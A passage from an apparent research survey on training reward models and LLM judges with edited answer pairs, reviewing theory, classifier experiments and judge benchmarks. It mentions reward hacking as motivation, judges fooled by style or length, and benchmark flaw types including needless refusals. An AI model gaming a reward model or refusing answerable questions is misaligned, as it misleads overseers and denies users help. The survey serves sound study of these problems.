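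But the same thing happens to any quality feature that the editors don't change. Suppose an answer's quality depends on its arithmetic and its citations, and editors change only the arithmetic. Each answer and its copy then have the same citations but opposite labels, so the classifier gives citations zero weight, just as it does with length.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 says when this makes augmentation worse than none. Every feature has a variance of 1 around its class mean, and both μᵣ and μₛ have a squared norm (the sum of their squared entries) of 1. The error is the average squared difference between the classifier's output and that of the robust solution, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Let s be the squared norm of the edited part of μᵣ, which can be read as the share of the quality signal that the edits cover. According to the proposition, augmentation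 does worse than no augmentation if

s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

At s = 0.5, the published formula gives an error of 1/3 with augmentation and 1/6 without it, so augmentation would double the error even if the edits covered half the quality signal.

However, the published proof wrongly sets the covariance between edited and unedited quality features to zero. The features are correlated because both depend on the label. Including the covariance changes the error with augmentation from 1/2 + s/(1 + s) − s to (1 − s)/(2(1 + s)). At s = 0.5 this is 1/6, the same as without augmentation. The correct threshold is therefore 0.5, and the qualitative conclusion still holds.

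Whether partial edits are worthwhile also depends on the test data. Under the same assumptions, the classifiers would label the following shares of examples correctly:

| Training data | Spurious features still predict the label | Spurious features unrelated to the label | Spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits cover a quarter of the quality signal | 69% | 69% | 69% |
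| Edits cover half | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edits cover all | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The middle column matches the test in Proposition 1 and has the same threshold of one half. On ordinary data, where the old correlations hold, even complete edits reduce accuracy. In the last column, which is closest to reward hacking, even edits that cover a quarter of the quality signal are better than none. Joshi and He also experimented with real text and found that classifiers trained on one kind of edit often did worse on others.

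### Whether pairwise training avoids the problem

Joshi and He's result applies directly if a developer adds edited answers to a pointwise judge's training data as separate examples. But with a pairwise loss, whatever the two answers share cancels out, so a pair that differs only in an arithmetic flaw does not push the judge's citation weight towards zero. Ordinary comparisons can still teach the judge that citations matter.

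The labels can still cause problems because developers usually label a flaw pair as a certain win for the original, whereas people disagree about ordinary comparisons. The following calculation is a simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model, not a published result.

Suppose people give arithmetic and citations a weight of 1 each. In a third of the ordinary comparisons, the answers differ only in arithmetic, in a third only in citations, and in a third in both, with the same answer better on both counts. The better answer wins 73% of the time when the answers differ in one respect and 88% when they differ in both. A judge trained on these comparisons learns the weights (1, 1).

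Suppose the training data also includes as many arithmetic flaw pairs as ordinary comparisons. If the original wins 73% of these pairs, which is how often people would choose it, the best weights remain (1, 1). If the original always wins, they become about (2.4, 0.7). The certain wins raise the arithmetic weight, which makes the judge overconfident whenever arithmetic and citations differ together. Training partly corrects this by lowering the citation weight.

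As a result, the judge weighs trade-offs incorrectly. Suppose one answer has sound arithmetic and a false citation, and another has faulty arithmetic and an accurate citation. People would be evenly split between them, but the judge would give the first answer an 85% chance of winning.

The loss is milder than in Joshi and He's classifier, where the unedited feature loses all its weight, because some ordinary comparisons here differ only in their citations. If arithmetic and citations always differed together, the arithmetic weight would keep growing and the citation weight would eventually turn negative. The judge would then prefer false citations when everything else was equal. Adding as many flaw pairs for citations as for arithmetic would restore the balance, but only between flaws that the developers had thought of. Less certain labels or a smaller share of flaw pairs would also reduce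 the distortion.

### When there are many spurious features

Nobody can list every spurious feature that a judge might use. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that such a list may be unnecessary if the pairs vary the quality features properly. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the attributes that matter for a question, such as accuracy and completeness, and then to rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time.

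Their theorem concerns an idealised version with k quality features and ℓ spurious ones, each either +1 or −1. The true reward depends only on the quality features and on products of two of them, and most of the possible weights are zero. The reward model may use any feature and any product of two. Each of m training pairs reverses one quality feature, chosen at random, and changes nothing else. Of all the weights that fit these pairs exactly, the method picks those with the smallest total absolute value. Statisticians call this approach sparse recovery. The theorem states that, with high probability,

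error ≤ C × R × (4/k + √(8 ln(k + ℓ)/m))

Here C is a constant, and R is the total size of all but the largest few true weights. If few enough weights are nonzero, R is zero and recovery is exact. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to k in the worst case.

The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm. With five quality features, increasing the number of spurious features from 100 to 10,000 would require only about twice as many pairs to keep the last term the same. If this held for real judges, developers could ignore the many possible biases and concentrate on a few qualities.

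However, the guarantee is uninformative at the scale Crome uses. The proof can set aside fewer than k/80 weights, so exact recovery of even one nonzero weight needs more than 80 quality features, and Crome uses five. With k = 5 and the constant from the proof, the bound is at least 4.5 times the total size of all the true weights, which is more than the error of a judge that scored every answer zero.

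The proof also has a gap. Its claim that the features are nearly uncorrelated across the pairs rests on the fact that any one quality feature changes in only one pair in k. But this reduces each feature's variance by the same factor as the covariance between features, while the proof uses a variance of 1. With the correct variance, the correlations don't shrink as k grows. For example, if 80% of answers are long, changes in accuracy and changes in the product of accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.6 for any k.

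Another limitation is that the flaw pairs provide no evidence against a plain preference for length, because both answers in a pair have the same length and any length weight fits the pairs equally well. This preference disappears in the theorem only because the method chooses the smallest weights. Developers do not train reward models that way. They usually include ordinary comparisons, in which length may help predict the winner, and they start from a network that may already favour length.

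The assumption that edits leave every spurious feature unchanged is the least likely to hold. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, and GPT-4o's tendency to correct typos during unrelated rewrites shows that editors also change things by accident. If every flawed copy is shorter than its original, the pairs again show only that a correct, long answer beats an incorrect, short one. In the two-feature example, this gives w₁ + w₂ = 2 again.

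Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits can also change spurious features. To counter this, they pair answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties, since both are irrelevant to it. In an additive model, this would remove the judge's weight on length for all answers. A more flexible judge could instead learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic, which would leave the bias in place for most of the answers it grades. Their own example allows for this, since they write that the ties teach a judge to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. Crome did improve results on several benchmarks, but the theorem does not cover these ties, so it cannot explain their contribution.

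### When pairs help a pointwise judge

Zangooei and colleagues ask when to add pairwise examples to a pointwise judge's training data. Their method, Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA), trains a single model on both formats. The usual alternative, merging, trains a pointwise model and a pairwise model separately and then averages their parameters.

Their comparison rests on curvature, which describes how quickly a loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. They approximate each loss by a quadratic function. For one parameter, with equal amounts of pointwise and pairwise data, joint training then gives

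θ = (h₁θ₁ + h₂θ₂)/(h₁ + h₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the values that pointwise and pairwise training would reach separately, and h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures. Joint training therefore gives more say to whichever loss depends more strongly on the parameter, while merging moves every parameter by the same fraction. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Parameter | Pointwise value (curvature) | Pairwise value (curvature) | Joint training | Equal merging |
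|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | 0 (4) | 2 (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on correctness | 1 (1) | 1.2 (9) | 1.18 | 1.1 |

The pairs in this example have answers of equal length, so the pairwise loss is flat in the length direction, and the value of 2 that training on pairs produced there is arbitrary. Merging keeps half of that value, while joint training is unaffected by it. If the two losses have equal curvature in every direction, merging and joint training give the same result.

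Merging itself helps because averaging two models cancels some of their random errors. This benefit is largest when the two training sets are independent and smaller when the pairs come from the same answers as the pointwise data, as they do in CPA.

From this, Zangooei and colleagues derive two conditions for pairwise data to be useful. The pairwise loss should barely move a judge that is already at the pointwise optimum, and it should be sharply curved in the directions that decide whether an answer meets the criterion. The formula for joint training and the comparison with merging follow mathematically from their approximations. They conjecture that CPA's pairs satisfy both conditions and that joint training will therefore beat merging. Joint training did beat merging on all six criteria they tested, but this is indirect evidence about the shape of the losses.

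They support the first condition by noting that a judge that scores every answer correctly will also choose correctly within each pair. The second condition depends on the pairs being minimal, and at least one of their examples is not. For a question about how to pickpocket a stranger, the original answer describes how close to stand, while the edited answer refuses and offers safety advice. The two answers differ in tone, length and almost every word, so a judge could learn to recognise stock refusal phrases instead of harmful content.

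The two conditions also conflict when labels are certain. If a judge gives the correct verdict a probability p, the usual loss is −ln p. Its slope with respect to the judge's log-odds has size 1 − p, and its curvature is p(1 − p). At p = 0.98 both are about 0.02, so a pair that the judge already gets right moves the judge little but also adds little curvature. At p = 0.5 the curvature rises to 0.25 and the slope to 0.5, so the pair moves the judge away from the pointwise optimum. Zangooei and colleagues also train their judge to write reasons, which makes the full loss more complicated, but for the verdict the first condition can hold only approximately.

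The analysis also treats the best pointwise judge as the target. If the pointwise labels favour long answers, that judge does too. Flaw pairs with answers of equal length provide no training signal about length, so joint training would leave the preference in place. Removing it would require neutral pairs, or pointwise data in which length no longer predicts the label.

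## Experiments with text classifiers

Researchers trained text classifiers on edited examples several years before methods for judges, such as Crome (2025) and CPA (2026), used them. The first experiments, in 2019 and 2020, used edits by crowd workers and experts. In 2020 and 2021, critics compared edited examples with ordinary ones, and in 2022 several groups had language models write more varied edits. A text classifier resembles a pointwise judge because it labels one input at a time, but the classifiers in these experiments were far smaller than today's judges.

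### Crowd workers' edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers revised each review. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and randomly chose one of the remaining revisions for each review, which gave them 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

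They then trained several classifiers, including a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions and was not pretrained here. After training on the original reviews, it classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would get 50%. When trained only on the edited reviews, it did better on those, with 89.1% correct against 62.5% on the originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on the originals (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on the edited reviews.

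Combining the two sets also doubled the amount of data, so Kaushik and colleagues trained the same network on 3,400 original reviews. Its accuracy was 80.4% on original reviews and 59.6% on edited ones. Training on 19,000 originals raised accuracy on edited reviews only to 68.0%.

A simpler linear classifier shows why the edits helped. When trained on either set alone, it associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so the words no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

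The benefit extended to reviews from other sources. With 3,400 training examples in each case, replacing half the originals with edited copies raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon product reviews and from 78.0% to 86.2% on Yelp. BERT, a language model Google had pretrained on a large body of text, gained 5.1 points on Amazon and 4.1 on Yelp.

The results were less favourable in natural language inference, where a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Workers took pairs from the SNLI dataset and edited one sentence of each to change the label. BERT trained on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, correctly classified 73.5% of ordinary examples and 67.1% of edited ones. When trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples instead, it correctly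 classified 77.8% and 55.4%, so training mostly on edited examples lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by about four points.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell edited text from original text. BERT identified edited film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. In the inference data, its accuracy was 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, where always choosing the more common answer would get 66.7%. So editing left clear traces in the film reviews but almost none in the inference examples.

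The sentiment classifiers could not use those traces of editing as a shortcut, because workers had made positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so an edited review was equally likely to be either. Flaw pairs for judges usually lack this balance. The edited copy is always the worse one, so a judge that learns to recognise editing can pass the test without finding the flaw. Developers could restore the balance by also correcting errors in bad answers, or by adding copies with neutral edits made by the same editor.

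### Contrast sets

The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020 were for testing, not training. Experts, usually the people who had built the original dataset, edited test examples from ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes each. The experts did not look at any model's answers while editing, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's quirks.

Gardner and colleagues proposed a stricter score called contrast consistency, the percentage of contrast sets in which a model labels every member correctly, including the original. When an edit flips a binary label, a classifier that overlooks the edit gives both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is then 50%, but its consistency is zero.

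Each dataset's model was at or near the best available at the time. These are five of the ten results:

| Dataset | Task | Original test score | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence fits two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
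| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The datasets use different scoring rules, so the rows are not directly comparable. Models' scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. People's scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, so the edited examples were not simply harder.

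The IMDb figures also suggest that when the classifier failed, it was usually because it missed the edit rather than because it misread the whole review. It got 89% of originals and edited copies right on average, and both members of 77.8% of pairs. These numbers are consistent only if it got exactly one member right in nearly all the other pairs, which means it gave both the same label.

In the last row, an expert changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase starting with "with" now describes the demanding instead of the talks. The parser rarely changed its analysis after such edits, although it scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser relied mostly on the words before the phrase, a flaw that an ordinary test set might never have revealed.

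### Edited examples against ordinary ones

Edits take time to write, so a developer needs to know whether they are worth more than the same number of new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this with the inference examples from 2019. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on three sets of data:

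- the 1,700 original examples that the crowd workers had started from
- those originals plus their edited copies, 8,300 in total
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples

The test was MNLI, an inference dataset with sentences from more varied sources. Adding the edited copies to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary examples worked at least as well. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier reading comprehension study by Khashabi and colleagues, which found that edited data did no better than ordinary data, and sometimes worse, unless an edit cost less than a new example.

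Edited data has less variety for its size because each copy repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

The edits hurt performance on one diagnostic test, which appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis to add a negation without changing the meaning. The classifier trained with edited copies did worse than the one trained on ordinary examples, and even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negative words and the contradiction label.

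Joshi and He confirmed this in 2021. Examples with a negation in the hypothesis were labelled as contradictions more often in the edited data than in the originals, presumably because many workers had added "not" as an easy way to contradict a sentence. Training with edits gave 49.6% accuracy on the same diagnostic test, compared with 57.5% for training on ordinary examples. The edits also strengthened a link between shared words and entailment. Minimal edits can therefore create the kind of spurious feature they are meant to remove if editors keep making the same type of change.

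### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He's main experiment tested a prediction of their linear model, that a classifier trained on edits to one quality feature may neglect the others. They sorted the workers' edits into six types:

- lexical: replacing a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running"
- insertion: only adding words, such as "tall" before "man"
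- deletion: only removing words
- phrase replacement: replacing a short phrase, such as "saw" with "had just met"
- quantifier: changing a number or quantity, such as "many" to "three"
- negation: adding or removing a negation

Three of the six types of edit had enough examples for training. For each of the three, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited copies, then tested it on all six types. They compared these models with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

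| Trained on | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave 79.3% on insertions but only 55.0% on negations, where ordinary data gave 69.3%. It also did worse than ordinary data on lexical, phrase and quantifier edits. Training on lexical edits did worse than ordinary data on every type except lexical edits. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others.

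The harm was smaller in a second experiment, on BoolQ, where edits made up less of the training data. Joshi and He used 9,427 training examples, only 683 of them edited. Training with lexical edits beat training on unedited data by between 1.7 and 11.8 points on all five types of edit tested. Training with negation edits still scored two or three points lower than training on unedited data when tested on lexical edits and phrase replacements. The two experiments also used different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of mixing, but the results fit the expectation that ordinary examples keep a model using the features that the edits leave unchanged.

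Using more types of edit also helped. Joshi and He started with insertions only and added one type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. Adding more edits from the same workers was less useful. Edited data beat ordinary data in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples but did worse in larger sets. New ordinary examples keep adding new features, whereas the workers seem to have run out of new kinds of edit.

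Neutral edits can also be too narrow. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that should rate how helpful a product review is, whether or not the reviewer liked the product. An editor who takes a cheerful review at face value will write a negative version of it but won't think to write the flat version that a sarcastic reviewer might have produced, so the classifier may still react to a flat tone. Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based only on the most likely reading of a text do not, in general, make a classifier ignore the spurious feature.

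### More varied edits

If repetitive edits were the problem, more varied ones should restore the benefit. Three projects tried this in 2022 with language models as editors.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, blanked out one phrase at a time in a premise and had GPT-3 fill the gap so that the label would change. They discarded replacements that relied on common negation words, then kept only those that moved a stronger inference model's prediction towards the new label. Human annotators judged that 83.1% of a sample had the intended label, about the same as for the crowd workers' edits. GPT-3's edits overlapped much less with one another, scoring 0.23 on a measure of repetition, compared with 0.79 for the workers' edits.

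On all ten tests of robustness and generalisation that use single examples, a RoBERTa model trained only on DISCO's 75,000 examples did better than one trained on a larger set of 100,000 ordinary examples. On the 2019 crowd-edited pairs, it labelled both members correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on ordinary examples. The editing may not explain the whole gain, because DISCO also started from the examples that a classifier found most ambiguous and filtered its edits with a stronger model. Ordinary examples chosen and filtered the same way might have helped too.

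In *CORE*, a retrieval system finds real sentences that express the opposite of the text to be edited, and GPT-3 uses words from them in its edit. On inference, adding about 9,500 CORE edits to the training data gave higher accuracy than adding as many new examples on three of ten test sets and lower accuracy on the other seven, in each case by a point or less. People had checked the new examples, whereas about 40% of a sample of 100 CORE edits had the wrong label. The CORE edits performed about as well despite these errors, which suggests that their variety helped.

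CORE did better on sentiment. Adding 1,700 of its edits to the IMDb training set raised accuracy on a set of tweets from 75.3% to 78.1%, while the same number of crowd workers' edits raised it to 75.8%. The comparison with ordinary data is less convincing, because adding 1,700 Amazon film reviews lowered accuracy on short film-review sentences by 11 points, so the Amazon reviews were probably unusual in some way.

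The closest match in size comes from *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), which loosened the requirement that edits be minimal. A version of GPT-2 trained on text with the opposite sentiment wrote a new sentence that had to keep the main things the original mentioned. For example, a gamer who "can't wait to buy" a game for the PS2 console became one who "can't recommend it" for PS2 or Xbox.

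Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 8,173 examples in every condition. In every condition except the first, 2,203 of these were edited. The figures are accuracies averaged over 30 runs.

| Edited examples | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic swaps of words for their antonyms | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
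| Crowd workers' edits | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

Edited data helped most on the contrast sets, which are themselves edited text. On the other three tests, the largest gain was 2.4 points. The looser edits beat the automatic swaps on every test, even though only about half the edits in a small sample from the version in the table had changed the sentiment. But the crowd workers' minimal edits did at least as well as the looser ones on every test except Yelp. The results therefore suggest that natural, varied edits work better than mechanical ones, but don't show that minimal edits are worse.

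When Howard and colleagues loosened the edits further by dropping the requirement to keep the original's content, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Tighter versions of their edits did better than looser ones on contrast sets, Twitter and Amazon.

Later work has kept the approach but used stronger editors. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, listed word pairs that gave away the label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", which appeared only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then edited the premises so that the same hypotheses also appeared with other labels, and any edit on which a panel of language models disagreed was discarded. Half of each training round was a fresh sample of ordinary examples, to stop the classifier from forgetting the original task.

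The share of pairs in which the classifier labeled both examples correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell one point to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted many of the same word pairs, so the gain does not show that the classifier could handle other kinds of edit.

### From classifiers to judges

The benefit of edited data shrank as pretraining improved. Three of the experiments above used the 2019 crowd workers' edits for training and Amazon reviews for testing, with the same number of examples with and without edits:

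| Classifier | Ordinary data | With edits | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, no pretraining | 65.9% | 82.7% | about a half |
| BERT | 80.0% | 85.1% | about a quarter |
| RoBERTa | 90.4% | 91.9% | about a sixth |

RoBERTa's training set was larger and contained a smaller share of edits, which may explain some of the decline. Joshi and He found the same tendency on MNLI under matched conditions. Edited data made little difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% compared with 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Their explanation is that better pretrained models can already learn the less common quality features from ordinary examples.

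Judges have far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so pairs that only teach them to ignore a crude clue may add little. But the trend comes from easy tasks, such as recognising a favourable product review, which RoBERTa can do with little help. A judge that has to find a gap in a long argument may learn more from an example of such a gap.

The finding that narrow edits have narrow effects seems more likely to carry over to AI judges. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026, when their small Qwen model learned to repair some kinds of bug but not others. Pairwise training may weaken this effect, because whatever the two answers share cancels out.

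Developers also can't assume that a judge has the same weaknesses as another model trained on the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest superficial patterns in MNLI, such as the presence of the word "never", and kept those that correlated with a label. They removed each pattern from examples without changing the correct label, which makes a neutral pair, and measured how much the classifier's verdict shifted. BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that influenced BERT. The sentiment data also contained such patterns, but the classifier did not rely on any of them, and training it to ignore them brought no benefit.

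Ravuru and Srivastava also found superficial patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. For this dataset they measured only correlations and did not edit the answers, so their work doesn't show whether any reward model uses those patterns.

These experiments help show whether training with pairs generalises, but they provide no direct evidence about reward hacking because none of them let another model adapt its text to the classifier.

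## Tests of whether judges notice a planted flaw

Text classifiers are only a rough guide to AI judges, so researchers also test judges directly on answers with planted flaws. A judge's score depends partly on how researchers define success, because a judge that rejects every answer will catch every flaw.

### Detection, false alarms and joint correctness

Suppose a pointwise judge sees both answers from each of 100 flaw pairs, one answer at a time. Its detection rate is the share of flawed copies it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean originals it rejects. Joint correctness gives credit for a pair only if the judge accepts the original and rejects the flawed copy, which is the rule behind Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency. Four invented judges show how the measures differ:

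| Judge | Detection | False alarms | Detection minus false alarms | Joint correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every answer | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Accepts every answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% on average |
| Rejects 60 flawed copies and 10 originals | 60% | 10% | 50 | 50–60% |

The judge that rejects everything has perfect detection but wrongly rejects every original, so its joint correctness is zero. The last judge's joint correctness depends on which pairs its ten false alarms fall in. It is 50 if the judge also rejected the flawed copy in all ten of those pairs, and 60 if it accepted the flawed copy in all ten.

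Subtracting a judge's false alarm rate from its detection rate gives zero if its verdicts are unrelated to the flaw. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this subtraction in a test where answers cite a clause of a document that has since been replaced. A detection counts only if the judge names that clause and says it is no longer in force.

A judge can reject a flawed answer for a reason other than the planted flaw, so it matters to ask for its reason. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), judges checked packets of evidence about research claims. On 447 packets, one judge gave the right verdict 415 times but identified only 307 of 484 planted faults. When given a calculator, the same judge identified 318 faults but gave only 383 correct verdicts.

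For a pairwise judge or a reward model, the usual measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the original. A judge that gives every original 9 out of 10 and every flawed copy 8 has perfect paired accuracy, but if the pass mark is 5, it still passes every flawed copy. Comparing two nearly identical answers is also easier than judging one, because the judge can see which words changed and then only has to decide which version is right.

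When testers show each pair in both orders, they can average the two results or give credit only when both are correct. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% under the averaging rule and zero under the stricter one.

### Earlier benchmarks

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better. For the largest group, they took an instruction, found a similar but different one, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a reference answer to the second, usually from a stronger model. These are not minimal pairs, because the answers differ in much more than whether they follow the instruction.

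With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. Its accuracy rose to 82.8% when the prompt included general rules, plus criteria for the particular instruction and a reference answer, both written by GPT-4. Two human experts agreed on 95% of a sample of these pairs. Two reward models chose correctly only 31.1% and 38.0% of the time, which is below chance, so they probably gave more weight to polish than to following the instruction.

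*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separated content from style more systematically. In one example, a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat uses the word "superposition", and the wrong answer uses "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which gives the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66 and reduced the correct answer's chance to 45.5%.

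RM-Bench has three versions of each correct and each wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine combinations, which fall into three levels of difficulty:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
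| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. SOLAR, a language model that also served as a judge, scored higher on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), which suggests that it favoured plainer answers. An average over all nine combinations would hide both preferences.

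Only the chat questions, the smallest of RM-Bench's four parts, use planted errors. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect attempt by GPT-4o, and the safety pairs contrast refusing with answering. They also studied four existing reward models and the language models that other researchers had trained with them. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained models' performance on other tasks, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07).

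Scores on RM-Bench have risen moderately since then. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to list the differences between two answers before choosing one. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench overall, above Skywork's 70.1% in 2024, but 73.1% on the chat part, below SOLAR's 78.6% that year. On the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, it scored 82.6%. The best proprietary model in the comparison on RM-Bench was GPT-4o, at 72.5%. The proprietary models all date from 2024, so these results do not show how well the strongest current models do.

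### RankJudge

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested judges on whole conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. One conversation in each pair is clean, and the other has a flaw in a single turn. There are seven types of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
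- inventing an answer that the source does not contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing a question that the source answers

The judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. In a five-turn conversation, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right.

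The two conversations share a source and a topic, but they are not a strict minimal pair. Tang and colleagues generated them separately because a judge could otherwise find the flaw by comparing the texts. They also gave the clean conversation a chance to go wrong in the same way. For example, if one assistant invents an answer, the user in the other conversation also asks something the source does not cover, and that assistant admits it doesn't know. RankJudge never pairs two clean conversations, and the judge knows from the prompt that the worse one has exactly one flaw. RankJudge therefore measures how well a judge finds and names a flaw that it knows is there, and does not provide a false-alarm rate.

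Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judges with the Bradley–Terry model by treating each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. A judge's rating rises when it solves a pair, and a pair's rating, its difficulty, rises when judges fail it. The chance that a judge is fully correct is

1/(1 + 10^((difficulty − rating)/400))

The median difficulty was 1525 for pairs in which the assistant failed to ask for clarification, and 849 for needless refusals and for invented answers. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to these medians for seven of the judges.

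| Judge | Rating | Missed clarification | Needless refusal or invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

Disorganised replies were nearly as hard as missed clarifications, with a median difficulty of 1475. In one example, both assistants gave the same three corrections to a user's mistaken account of a paper. The flawed reply contained no false sentences, but it opened with a minor detail about training settings and left the main point for later.

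Weaker judges often labelled other flaws as evasion. The weakest overused the label by 41.6 percentage points, while the strongest used every label at a rate within two points of its true share. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to identify the type of flaw, the order of the judges hardly changed, but the gaps between them narrowed. So in some of their failures, the weaker judges had found the right turn but misnamed the flaw.

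GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, and this affected its own score as a judge. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A model seems to find flaws more easily in conversations it wrote, so a developer who tests a judge on pairs made by the same model will probably overestimate the judge.

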